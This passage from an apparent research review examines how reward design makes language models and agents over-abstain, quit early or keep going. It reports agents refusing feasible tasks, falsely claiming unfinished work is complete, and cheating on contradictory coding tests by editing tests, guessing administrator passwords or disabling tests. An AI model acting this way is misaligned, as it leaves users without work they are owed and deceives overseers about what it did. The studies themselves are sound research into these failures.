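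An experiment with logic puzzles tested whether improvement can save such a run. The model got a guaranteed reward for making an unproven claim, instead of for saying "I don't know". One version of the training rewarded attempts that passed a check. The other rewarded attempts at random, as often as the starting model's attempts had succeeded, so improving did not increase the reward. There were nine matched pairs of runs, with rewards slightly or moderately too low to make attempts worthwhile for the starting model. Attempts survived in five of the nine runs with a real check and in none of the nine with random rewards, so improvement made the difference.

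### How hard questions can silence easy ones

A model can also stop answering questions it already gets right. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The gate opens, and the model answers, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is an underlying number. Raising v makes an answer more likely.

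Training moves v according to how much an attempt earns on average and how strongly the KL anchor pulls the model back to its starting behaviour. If q is the chance that an attempt is right, an attempt earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. For a single question, the push on v is

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the strength of the anchor. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much p changes when v changes slightly. It is largest when the model answers half the time and shrinks towards zero as the model approaches always answering or always abstaining.

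The factor multiplies both terms, so the reward signal and the anchor weaken together. The table shows this at λ = 4.5 for a question that the model gets right in 25% of attempts, so an attempt loses 3.125 points on average. The starting model attempts the question 88% of the time, and β is 0.001, a typical value.

| Chance of answering | p(1 − p) | Push towards abstaining (reward) | Pull back towards answering (anchor) |
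|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.031 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.003 | 0.000009 |

The anchor's pull weakens as the answer rate falls toward zero, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than v − v₀ grows as the model moves away from its starting point. At an answer rate of 0.1%, the pull is about 50 times weaker than at 50%. In one of Che and colleagues' calculations with β = 0.01, the anchor would stop the decline only at an answer rate of about one in ten trillion.

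The KL penalty that anchors the model to its starting point also does little to discourage total abstention. For a model that started by answering 88% of the time, the KL divergence of always abstaining is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a coefficient of 0.001, this deducts about 0.002 points per question. Standard training recipes compute the divergence by averaging over the trained model's responses. Computed in the opposite direction, averaging over the starting model's responses, the penalty would grow without limit as answers disappeared.

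Learning to abstain is correct on the hard question in the table, but it does damage when it carries over to easy questions. Suppose a training set has 80 questions that the model gets right 25% of the time and 20 that it gets right 95% of the time. At λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82% and an attempt at an easy question earns 0.725 points on average. The best policy answers the easy questions, declines the hard ones and earns 14.5 points in total, while answering everything loses 235.5 points.

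If the model had a separate gate for each question, training would close the 80 gates on the hard questions and open the 20 on the easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that with separate gates and a weak anchor, training reaches the right decision on almost every question. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question. In the simplest case, an update adds the same amount to v for all of them. The hard questions' losses far outweigh the easy questions' gains, so v falls for every question and the model begins to decline the easy ones too.

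In this theory, training collapses into silence only if answering everything loses points on average, questions share the parameters that control the gate, and abstention is a separate action that the model either takes or doesn't. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse in the cases that Che and colleagues analyse. The shared part of their gate must also be limited in what it can express. It reads a confidence signal between 0 and 1, so it can separate easy questions from hard ones only by putting a large weight on that signal.

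That weight grows very slowly during the collapse, roughly with the logarithm of training time. As it grows, more of the few answers the model still gives are to easy questions. In the theory, the average attempt eventually earns points again and the answer rate starts to climb, but this can take much longer than any realistic training run.

### Why the reward keeps rising

A developer watching the average reward might not notice that a model has stopped answering. In the example with 80 hard and 20 easy questions, a model that answers everything averages −2.355 points per question, a model that answers nothing averages 0, and the best policy averages 0.145. Going silent therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement while coverage falls from 100% to zero, and the missing 6% is easy to overlook on a chart.

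Che and colleagues prove that, for a learner that follows the exact gradient, the average reward approaches zero from below, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Doubling the training time therefore about halves the gap. They recommend treating a smooth reward curve that levels off near zero as a possible sign of collapse, because it looks the same as successful training. Plotting coverage separately on questions the model is known to answer well would show whether it has collapsed.

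They also ran a comparison that changed only the anchor, which none of the runs in the previous section did. In their simulation, half the questions had a 90% chance of success and half had a 20% chance, and λ was 4.5. When the confidence signal was strong, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions. With the usual KL anchor, the final model answered none when it always took the more likely of its two options. When they replaced that anchor with a penalty on how far the parameters moved, the model answered 46.8%. This replacement failed when the confidence signal was weak. When λ was 1, the threshold was below the average chance of success, which was 55%, and the model did not collapse even with the usual KL anchor.

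### How dividing by the spread hides the penalty

Standard GRPO adds a distortion of its own, because it divides each score by the spread within the group. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer. Its score is −λ, the group average is −λ/8, and the spread is λ√7/8. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives

(−λ + λ/8) ÷ (λ√7/8) = −√7, or about −2.65.

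The penalty λ cancels, so a lone wrong answer has the same advantage whether λ is 0.1 or 20. In a group of G responses, a lone wrong answer has an advantage of −√(G − 1) and a lone right answer has +√(G − 1) (±2.65 when G = 8). The model therefore learns as though right and wrong answers counted equally, which sets the effective threshold for answering at 50%, whatever the developers intended.

This applies when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. Che and colleagues tested it by training a small gate on fixed signals from a language model, with groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When the answer rate was below about one per group, the push on the gate didn't depend on the penalty. Making the groups four times larger changed this threshold rate by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

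The distortion can cause too much abstention or too little, depending on the intended penalty. At λ = 4.5, the model should decline any question it has less than an 82% chance of getting right, but when answers are rare, training encourages it to attempt anything above 50%, so it guesses too often. If λ is below 1, the intended threshold is below 50%, and the same distortion teaches the model to decline questions it should attempt.

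*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) points out that λ also cancels in every group that has errors and abstentions but no right answer, however common answers are. The two groups from the first table show the consequence when the penalty is 0.1.

| Group | Advantage of abstaining, average subtracted only | Advantage of abstaining, also divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 3 abstaining | +0.06 | +1.29 |
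| 1 right, 4 wrong, 3 abstaining | −0.08 | −0.21 |

Across both groups, one attempt in ten is right, slightly above the 9% threshold, so the model should answer. Subtracting the average gives a small net push towards answering. Dividing by the spread magnifies the first group about 21 times and the second only about 3 times, so the net push is strongly towards abstaining.

Yang and colleagues trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. With λ = 0.1 and standard GRPO, the agents were abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. This may be partly because the researchers had deleted the evidence for other training questions, and abstaining on those earned a full point. When the researchers only subtracted the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty controlled the agents' behaviour again.

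They also found the opposite failure, guessing, with a binary reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence they had deleted, and after 100 steps it abstained on only 3% to 14%. The other reward had led to needless abstention, even though both gave wrong answers little or no penalty.

Other analyses also find that the group comparison can distort a reward in more than one direction. *UCPO* (2026) studies training that gives a fixed positive reward for expressing uncertainty. When few answers are right, this reward is easier to earn than the one for a right answer, and the model can end up expressing uncertainty every time. When most answers are right, the group average is high, so even reasonable uncertainty gets a negative advantage. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a model predicts the probability of random events. Dividing by the spread pushes it towards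 overconfident predictions, and leaving out the division largely removes the bias.

Some training recipes discard groups in which every response gets the same score and sample new ones, so that every group in a batch contributes to the update. This doesn't help a model that has almost stopped answering. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, over 99% of its groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the recipe has to generate about 125 times as many responses to fill a batch. Che and colleagues prove that the expected push per generated response doesn't change, because the discarded groups had no effect anyway and the remaining ones still push in the same direction.

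### A collapse on questions the model could answer

To test the theory on full language models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions at λ = 4.5. In the training data, 80% of the questions were hard, with a success rate between 15% and 35%, and 20% were easy, with a success rate of at least 90%. The model had to begin each response with either an answer token or a refusal token, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer without sampling. A refusal ended the response.

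They used a training method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The distortion that this division causes in standard GRPO therefore couldn't explain any collapse.

Across 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002.

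When the researchers forced the model to answer each question 256 times, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. At that accuracy, each attempt would have earned between 0.67 and 0.84 points on average, while abstaining earned nothing. Because the reward favoured answering these questions, the model's silence was over-abstention by the strictest test, and it came from a failure of learning.

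In a control, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor and the random numbers. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. Removing their reward signal isn't a remedy, because it also removes the reason to decline hard questions.

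Both forces had also weakened by the end of the collapsed runs, when the measured gradient of the reward was zero and that of the anchor was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although this model started more cautiously. Even before training, it answered only about half of the easy questions when it had the option to refuse. Its median answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model was still declining many questions it could answer. None of the smaller models recovered within 8,000 steps. The late recovery fits the theory, but one run can't show how often recovery happens or how long it usually takes.

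Bottman and Oblomkov provide independent evidence that training on some questions changes decisions on others. In one of their logic models, an update on one kind of puzzle shifted the model's decisions on the other kind about as much as an update on a puzzle of that same kind did, as if a single setting controlled the decisions on all of them.

They saw the consequences in a model that judged whether programs had bugs. When its training data included both correct and buggy programs, it recognised only 26% of the buggy ones at step 10, because it had learned to call correct programs correct and did the same with buggy ones. When it trained on buggy programs alone, it recognised 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy. Removing the examples that teach a model to give one answer can make it give the other too often.

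### Does the theory fit the runs that kept answering?

If the theory is right, a model whose accuracy on attempted questions starts above the answering threshold should not collapse. The table compares accuracy with the threshold for runs from the previous section. The accuracy figures are from before training, except in the last row, which uses a model trained without a penalty. All are for test questions, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy on the training data.

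| Training | Accuracy when answering (%) | Threshold (%) | Declined after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, λ = 1 | 53 | 50 | 24 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite on MedMCQA, λ = 0.6 | 47 | 37.5 | 7 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, λ = 1.9 | 68 | 65 | 41 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, λ = 3 | 53 | 75 | 34 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, λ = 1 | 41 | 50 | 54 |
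| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, λ = 1 | 34 | 50 | 83 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite on MedMCQA, λ = 1 | 47 | 50 | 78 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite on MedMCQA, λ = 1.9 | 47 | 65 | 100 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, λ = 10 | 88 | 91 | 34 |

The first three models started above the threshold, and none collapsed. The other six started below it, and only one declined everything. Low starting accuracy therefore seems to allow collapse but not guarantee it. The pattern also isn't specific evidence for Che and colleagues' explanation, because a sensible model would also abstain more when its accuracy is low compared with the threshold.

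Che and colleagues note that two of the successes, Wei and colleagues and *TIAR*, used λ = 1, where dividing by the spread leaves the threshold at its intended 50% even when answers are rare. They also suggest that the training questions in those experiments were probably easy enough, or came with enough supporting text, that answering every question earned more than abstaining. The table supports this for Wei and colleagues' main run. The theory also fits their run that collapsed under the rule-based grader, because answering probably no longer earned more there.

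The explanation works less well for Wei and colleagues' run at λ = 3. The model's starting accuracy was more than 20 points below the threshold, but it still answered two thirds of the questions. The web pages supplied with each question may have given it a clear basis for treating questions differently. Chen and colleagues' result is harder to explain, because their reward was never higher for answering than for abstaining, yet their model kept answering many questions. Stopping training early may have prevented a collapse, but they didn't test that.

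The puzzle model trained at λ = 10, which declined nearly all the easy puzzles before recovering, looks more like the late escape described by the theory. But it had no KL anchor, and it was also learning to finish its reasoning within the length limit, which would have increased the average reward for attempting an answer. The recovery could be explained by this improvement or by the model learning to separate easy puzzles from hard ones better.

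The number of models at risk depends on the penalty and on how much the models know. Che and colleagues argue that at least 33 of the models in the first round of AA-Omniscience would have drifted towards abstaining if trained on such questions at λ = 1, because they gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. This assumes that a model declines whenever its confidence falls below a sharp cutoff. Recent models are less at risk by this measure. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and 12% wrong on the current version of the benchmark, so its attempts would lose points on average only if the penalty were above about 6.6.

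The direct evidence for the collapse comes from two models in one family, Qwen2.5, and the researchers chose the training questions to meet the theory's conditions. 80% of the questions were hard, 20% were easy and almost none were in between, so the easy questions had little influence on the shared parameters. A model trained on a more even mix might collapse more slowly or not at all. The mathematical analysis also leaves out features of real training, such as limits on the size of each update.

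The forced first token may matter most, because it made the model choose whether to answer before it had written anything about the question, when it had the least information about how hard the question was. In most of the abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the model had first tried a line of reasoning and run into trouble. A model that decides at that point can use what it learned from the attempt. Che and colleagues did not test whether such a model would collapse in the same way.

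## Do agents give up on tasks they could finish?

Some do, and in one experiment a very small reward for abstaining made an agent give up on every task. An agent is a language model that works in steps, for example by running a search, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It can abstain at the end of a task or quit at any earlier step. But most agents that stop early report that the work is finished, and others keep going long after a task has become impossible.

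### Why quitting is easier to learn than finishing

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 36% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time completes only about 1%. At a 1% success rate, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts contain no success. An agent can always quit, and doing so takes one short message. If quitting earns even slightly more than failing, it scores highest in every one of those groups where at least one attempt quits.

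An agent can also quit at any step of a task, so a small change in its chance of quitting at each step can greatly change how many tasks it finishes. If that chance is 2%, the agent abandons about a third of its 20-step tasks.

Developers sometimes penalise agents for each step or token to make them faster, which further encourages quitting. Suppose success earns 1 point, failing or quitting earns nothing, and each step loses 0.01 points. An agent with 40 steps left should continue to the end only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. With 10 steps left it needs only 10%, because the penalty for earlier steps applies whether or not it continues. Starting can be worthwhile with a somewhat lower chance of success if the agent can quit once a task is going badly. But a penalty that looks negligible can still make long tasks not worth attempting.

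### How a reward of 0.05 stopped a search agent from answering

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require combining several facts. The agent could search Wikipedia for up to 20 turns and was told it could reply "not enough information". A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the researchers varied the reward for abstaining.

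They trained both the original model and a copy that had first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, averaged over three test sets.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Original model | After worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |
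| 0.05 | 5% | 0 / 0.1 / 99.9 | – |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0 / 0.1 / 99.9 | – |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0 / 7.9 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 |
| 0.40 | 40% | – | 46.9 / 19.3 / 33.8 |
| 0.60 | 60% | – | 43.8 / 14.1 / 42.1 |
| 0.80 | 80% | – | 42.6 / 13.3 / 44.1 |

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, the agent should attempt any question it has more than a 5% chance of getting right. Abstaining every time scores 0.05 per question, while the model trained with no abstention reward would score about 0.49 under the same rule. Training therefore failed to find a policy that scores about ten times as much.

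Only the reward changed between these runs, so it caused the collapse. All three positive values of the reward led to near-total abstention, so one unlucky run can't explain the result. The 5% threshold accounts only for the reward for the final answer, but the training also rewarded the agent for citing the right documents. The training used no KL anchor.

Zhang and colleagues blame "lazy refusal", meaning that abstaining is much easier than searching in several steps. That explains why the model might drift towards abstaining, but not why 0.05 points for abstaining would outweigh a full point for a right answer. In Che and colleagues' theory, collapse happens only if the average attempt earns less than abstaining, so the agent would have to start with less than 5% accuracy. This seems unlikely, because the researchers had removed training questions that the model never got right in a trial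 run.

A more likely explanation is that GRPO distorts the advantages when it divides them by the spread of rewards within each group of 16 responses. If 12 responses are wrong and 4 are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73, even though the reward for abstaining is only 0.05. If one of the wrong answers is replaced with a right one, the advantage of abstaining becomes −0.10. The first group therefore pushes the agent towards abstaining about 17 times as strongly as the second pushes it away. An agent that rarely succeeds early in training will produce many groups with no right answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation by training without the division.

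The worked examples probably helped because the agent already answered 53% of the test questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, which meant that many more of its groups contained right answers. At a reward of 0.2, it abstained on 23.9% of questions, compared with 92.1% for the original model.

Even so, its abstention rate didn't match the rewards well. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.2, 28% of the answers it gave up had been right, above the 20% at which answering scores more than abstaining. Under the 0.2 rule it earned 0.536 points per question, while the model trained with no abstention reward would have earned 0.554. At 0.8 it guessed too much. Only about three quarters of its answers were right, so it would have earned more by always abstaining.

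### What unanswerable questions teach

Developers can also teach abstention by adding training questions that have no answer, on which abstaining earns the point. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the original model, how often the agent abstained depended heavily on how many they added. With 10% unanswerable questions in the training data, it abstained on 6.0% of the test questions. With 20% it abstained on 29.3%, and with 30% on 52.2%. Its share of right answers fell from 47.2% with no unanswerable questions to 30.5% with 30%.

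Zhang and colleagues describe this as another collapse, but much of it may have been a sensible response to the training data. Suppose 30% of the questions are unanswerable and the agent can't tell which ones. Abstaining then earns 0.3 points on average. An attempt earns 0.7 times the agent's chance of being right when the question does have an answer, so attempting is better only if that chance is above 43%. About 32% of the answers the agent replaced with abstentions had been right, which is below that threshold, so training rewarded it for abstaining on hard questions that it couldn't tell apart from unanswerable ones.

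Even with 30% unanswerable questions, the agent trained on worked examples abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions. All of its examples had ended in a successful answer, so it probably produced too few abstentions for training to reinforce. Adding abstentions to the examples had a modest effect, which didn't grow as more were added. When abstentions made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples, the agent abstained on 10.7% to 13.1% of questions before any reinforcement learning.

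### A reward that corrects itself

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets a different abstention reward for each question. They first estimate p, the chance of a right answer, using a model trained without abstention. They treat any estimate below 5% as 5%. The reward for abstaining starts at

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with a 30% chance of success, abstaining earns 0.70 points when γ is 1 but only 0.21 when γ is 0.2. An attempt earns p on average, so it breaks even with abstaining when p = 1 − p^γ. That is 50% when γ is 1 and about 25% when γ is 0.2.

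The second part of the method compares how often the agent abstains in each batch with the rate the estimates imply. If it abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls towards −1, which is worse than the reward for a wrong answer. If it abstains too rarely, the reward rises towards 1. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the actual rate is 60%, which is halfway from 20% to 100%. The reward then moves halfway to −1, so on the question with a 30% chance of success it drops from 0.21 to −0.39. Zhang and colleagues smooth this correction over several training steps so it doesn't react to chance variation between batches.

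The table shows the results in the same format as before.

| Courage factor γ | Break-even chance | Original model | After worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32.2 / 31.8 / 36.0 | 45.8 / 15.9 / 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 38.1 / 22.4 / 39.5 | 48.4 / 21.0 / 30.6 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 45.9 / 29.5 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |
| 0.125 | 19% | 48.7 / 40.9 / 10.4 | 54.5 / 33.0 / 12.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |

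None of these runs collapsed, even without worked examples. The correction for excess abstentions is probably the main reason. When γ is 0.2, abstaining on any question with less than a 77% chance of success initially earns more than 0.05 points, and a fixed reward of 0.05 had been enough to cause a collapse. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two parts of the method separately. The correction has to act early, because even a reward of −1 doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that already abstains every time.

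Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2. After worked examples, this setting cut wrong answers by 15.7 points and right ones by only 2.3, compared with no abstention reward. RA-F1 rose from 55.6% to 58.5%. The fixed reward of 0.2 gave slightly fewer wrong answers than γ = 0.2 (27.3% against 27.9%) but also 4 points fewer right ones.

The preference for γ = 0.2 depends on RA-F1, which rewards attempts even when they are fairly unlikely to succeed. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the γ = 0.2 agent scores 25.0 points per 100 questions, while AWA-RL with γ = 1 scores 29.9 and the fixed reward of 0.6 scores 29.7. A well-chosen fixed reward can therefore do about as well as AWA-RL for an agent that has already learned from worked examples. AWA-RL helps more with agents that have not learned from such examples, which collapsed under every positive fixed reward Zhang and colleagues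 tried.

### When agents call feasible tasks impossible

Agents can also give up by declaring that a task can't be done. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums. A few tasks were impossible, such as finding a phone number that the site didn't list. Agents were told to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this instruction, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers then removed the instruction.

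| Instructions to GPT-4 | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognised | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line about impossible tasks | 8.6% | 77.8% | 11.7% |
| Without it | 13.0% | 44.4% | 14.4% |

These percentages are out of 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones. Without the line, GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks but failed to recognise 12 more impossible ones. The experiment isolates the effect of the prompt's wording, since it used the same model with no further training.

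GPT-4 had wrongly rejected about 426 feasible tasks. If it attempted all of them once the line was removed, only about one in twelve of those rejections had prevented a success. The others were still false, because whether a website allows a task doesn't depend on the agent's ability, but quitting may have been reasonable for an agent that was going to fail. Removing the line barely changed how many feasible tasks GPT-3.5 completed, but cut the share of impossible tasks the model recognised from 58.3% to 8.3%.

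Some newer agents are much better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Benchmarks of desktop computer use, such as OSWorld, also include tasks that can't be done. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a test of a pared-down agent on 50 desktop tasks, 14 of them infeasible. The agent recognised all 14 and completed 33 of the 36 feasible ones. The paper also describes a case in which the agent wrongly declared a task infeasible after finding that two photo-editing programs were missing. Earlier runs had completed the same task.

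The prompt in *CURA* (2026), another system for computer use, guards against this mistake. A planning model may flag a task as probably infeasible but must still write a plan. A second model then attempts the task and confirms that the task is infeasible only if the attempt can't succeed.

### Stopping early and claiming to be finished

Agents that stop early usually claim to have finished the task rather than saying it is impossible. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs of seven models on research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent chose to stop in 66% of the runs, typically after using about a third of its time. In 87% of those cases, it claimed in its last message that the work was complete.

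Many of these agents could probably have improved their results. Zheng and colleagues compared them with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept working. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100. On a second benchmark, which tests software engineering, the gain was 7.2 points. None of these studies forced an agent to continue, and this comparison comes closest, but the runs that kept going may have had more promising ideas left to try.

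In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. The agent had done no work at all in only 3% of these early finishes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent running on Qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis but run no experiment, and it announced that it was ready for its next instruction.

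The rate of early stopping differs greatly between models. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write whole software projects, Qwen3-Thinking stopped early on 49% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. The paper attributes early stopping to overconfidence, because the agents acted as if their work had passed checks they never ran. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) also links early stopping to weak self-checking, but finds that many other runs ran out of time.

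Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, show that agents stop early more often as tasks get longer. They gave five models business tasks of increasing size, such as publishing a set of linked documents, and limited the tool calls for each task based on the number a reference solution needed. They then looked at the failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest, the agent had met less than a quarter of the task's goals and had more than half of its tool calls left.

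Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst affected by early stopping. On the largest tasks, its typical failed answer met about 1% of the goals and left 96% of the allowance unused. Grok 4.6 completed 52% of tasks of that size, so long tasks don't inevitably lead to early stopping.

An agent that leaves work undone but reports success is not abstaining in the usual sense, because it tells the user something false, whereas a model that says "I don't know" admits that it has no answer. Penalising false reports of success might therefore make such agents report their work more accurately without making them complete more of it.

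### Agents that won't stop

The opposite failure, in which agents keep going when they should stop, is at least as well documented. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose automated tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. The prompt told agents to stop and explain the problem if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks with self-contradictory tests.

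Some agents cheated less when they could end the run by flagging the task for a human. The cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance on ordinary, solvable tasks "relatively small". Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating on a set of shorter problems, from 92% of the time under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest.

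In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in newer coding agents. They took solvable repair tasks and added faults such as a read-only folder, which only a person could fix, or a connection that failed twice and then recovered. When a task needed outside help, agents had usually seen enough evidence of this within eight steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used the entire 80-step budget. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests.

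Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget to 6.7%. It also made one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, give up too soon. Its success rate on faults that would have cleared fell from 70.1% to 63.7% (from 143 repairs to 130 in 204 runs). In nine of those runs, it handed over the task without repairing anything, although the connection would have recovered after two failed calls.

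In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful run had used. They told models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. The best model, GPT-5.5, went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, with 73.9%. Having one model plan and another carry out the plan lowered this rate, to 2.6% for the best pair. But an agent that rejected every task would score 0%, so this measure should be reported with a matching count of feasible tasks that the agent wrongly rejected.

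Smaller search agents can also detect a problem and fail to act on it. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters identified their search results as useless but mostly kept searching. Search-R1, an earlier search agent, hadn't learned to stop either. It was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, so it got no reward for stopping.

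### Which causes have researchers isolated?

Only Zhang and colleagues' experiment changes the reward for abstaining while keeping the rest of the training the same. The other studies vary something else or only observe what agents do.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward for abstaining | Effect of the reward |
| Zhou and colleagues | One line of the prompt | Effect of wording |
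| Zhong and colleagues | Prompt, or an option to abort | Effect of wording or a way out |
| Chen and colleagues | Handoff tool plus instructions | Joint effect of both |
| Liu and colleagues | Task size; separately, the whole agent set-up | Effect of longer tasks, and of several set-up changes at once |
| Zheng and colleagues, *BABA-Bench*, *NL2Repo-Bench* | Nothing that would separate causes of stopping | The behaviour only |

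An agent can stop early on a long task even when context limits, which restrict how much text a model can take in at once, aren't the cause. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using a tenth of its tool calls, and gave the same final answer again when asked to confirm. Many systems replace part of a run's record with a summary when it grows too long, and the agent may then lose track of what remains, but this run stopped before that happened. Context limits may still contribute to early stopping in other runs.

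The software around a model can greatly affect how many tasks it finishes. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in Liu and colleagues' main set-up and 84% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model could therefore finish many of the tasks it had failed in the main set-up. The two set-ups differed in their tool interface, provider route and handling of long records, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the improvement.

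The length of the examples an agent learns from also affects how long it persists. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with different limits on the length of the example runs. Agents trained with the shortest limit gave up too soon, and those trained with the longest kept working on tasks they had already solved, sometimes breaking a correct solution. On one task, the agent trained with the longest limit succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, while one trained with half that limit succeeded in 5 of 8 and took fewer steps.

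The evidence on penalties for steps and length is weaker. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that penalising tool use heavily early in training may teach agents to avoid tools altogether, but presents this as a risk, not a measured result. *MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states that phone-operating agents rewarded only for success often learn to "give up" early. Such a reward does not directly favour quitting, because quitting earns no more than failing.

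Shi and colleagues reward faster successes and penalise early failures. An agent that quits at step 5 of a possible 50 receives 90% of the maximum penalty, and one that fails at the last step receives none. This discourages quitting, but it also gives an agent with an impossible task a reason to use up its remaining steps.

A simpler design penalises length only when the agent succeeds. *MobileRL* (2025) does this for phone tasks and *FrogNano* (2026) for coding. A failed run gets no reward however short it is, so an agent can't gain by failing quickly. To find out how much step penalties contribute to early quitting, researchers could train otherwise identical agents with the penalty on every run, on successful runs only, or on no runs. They could then compare how often each agent abandons tasks that it can complete when made to continue.

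## Can the reward depend on whether the model could have answered?

Developers can roughly estimate whether the model could have answered a question by sampling several answers and checking whether any is right, then set the reward accordingly. Abstaining should earn less if any answer is right, because the model may know it, and more if they are all wrong. However, a few samples only show whether the model can produce a right answer at all, and whether it should answer or abstain depends on how often it does.

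### Labels made before training

The simplest version checks once, before training starts, whether the model can answer each question. Wei and colleagues used labels of this kind both in their supervised baseline and in a reward. If all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong, "I don't know" earned +1 and every other response earned −1. On the remaining questions, the model got the usual +1, 0 or −1.

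Under the ternary reward, the average score over four test sets at λ = 1 fell with the labels, from 25.6 to 23.2 points per 100 questions. The share of wrong answers barely changed (18.8% against 18.9%), so the score fell because the model gave fewer right answers. Under a binary reward, the same labels raised the average score from 4.5 to 11.7, probably because they provided the only incentive to abstain.

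Fixed labels go out of date as the model learns. This is especially harmful under Wei and colleagues' rule, because a model that learns the answer to a question labelled unknown loses a point for answering correctly.

### How KARL updates the reward during training

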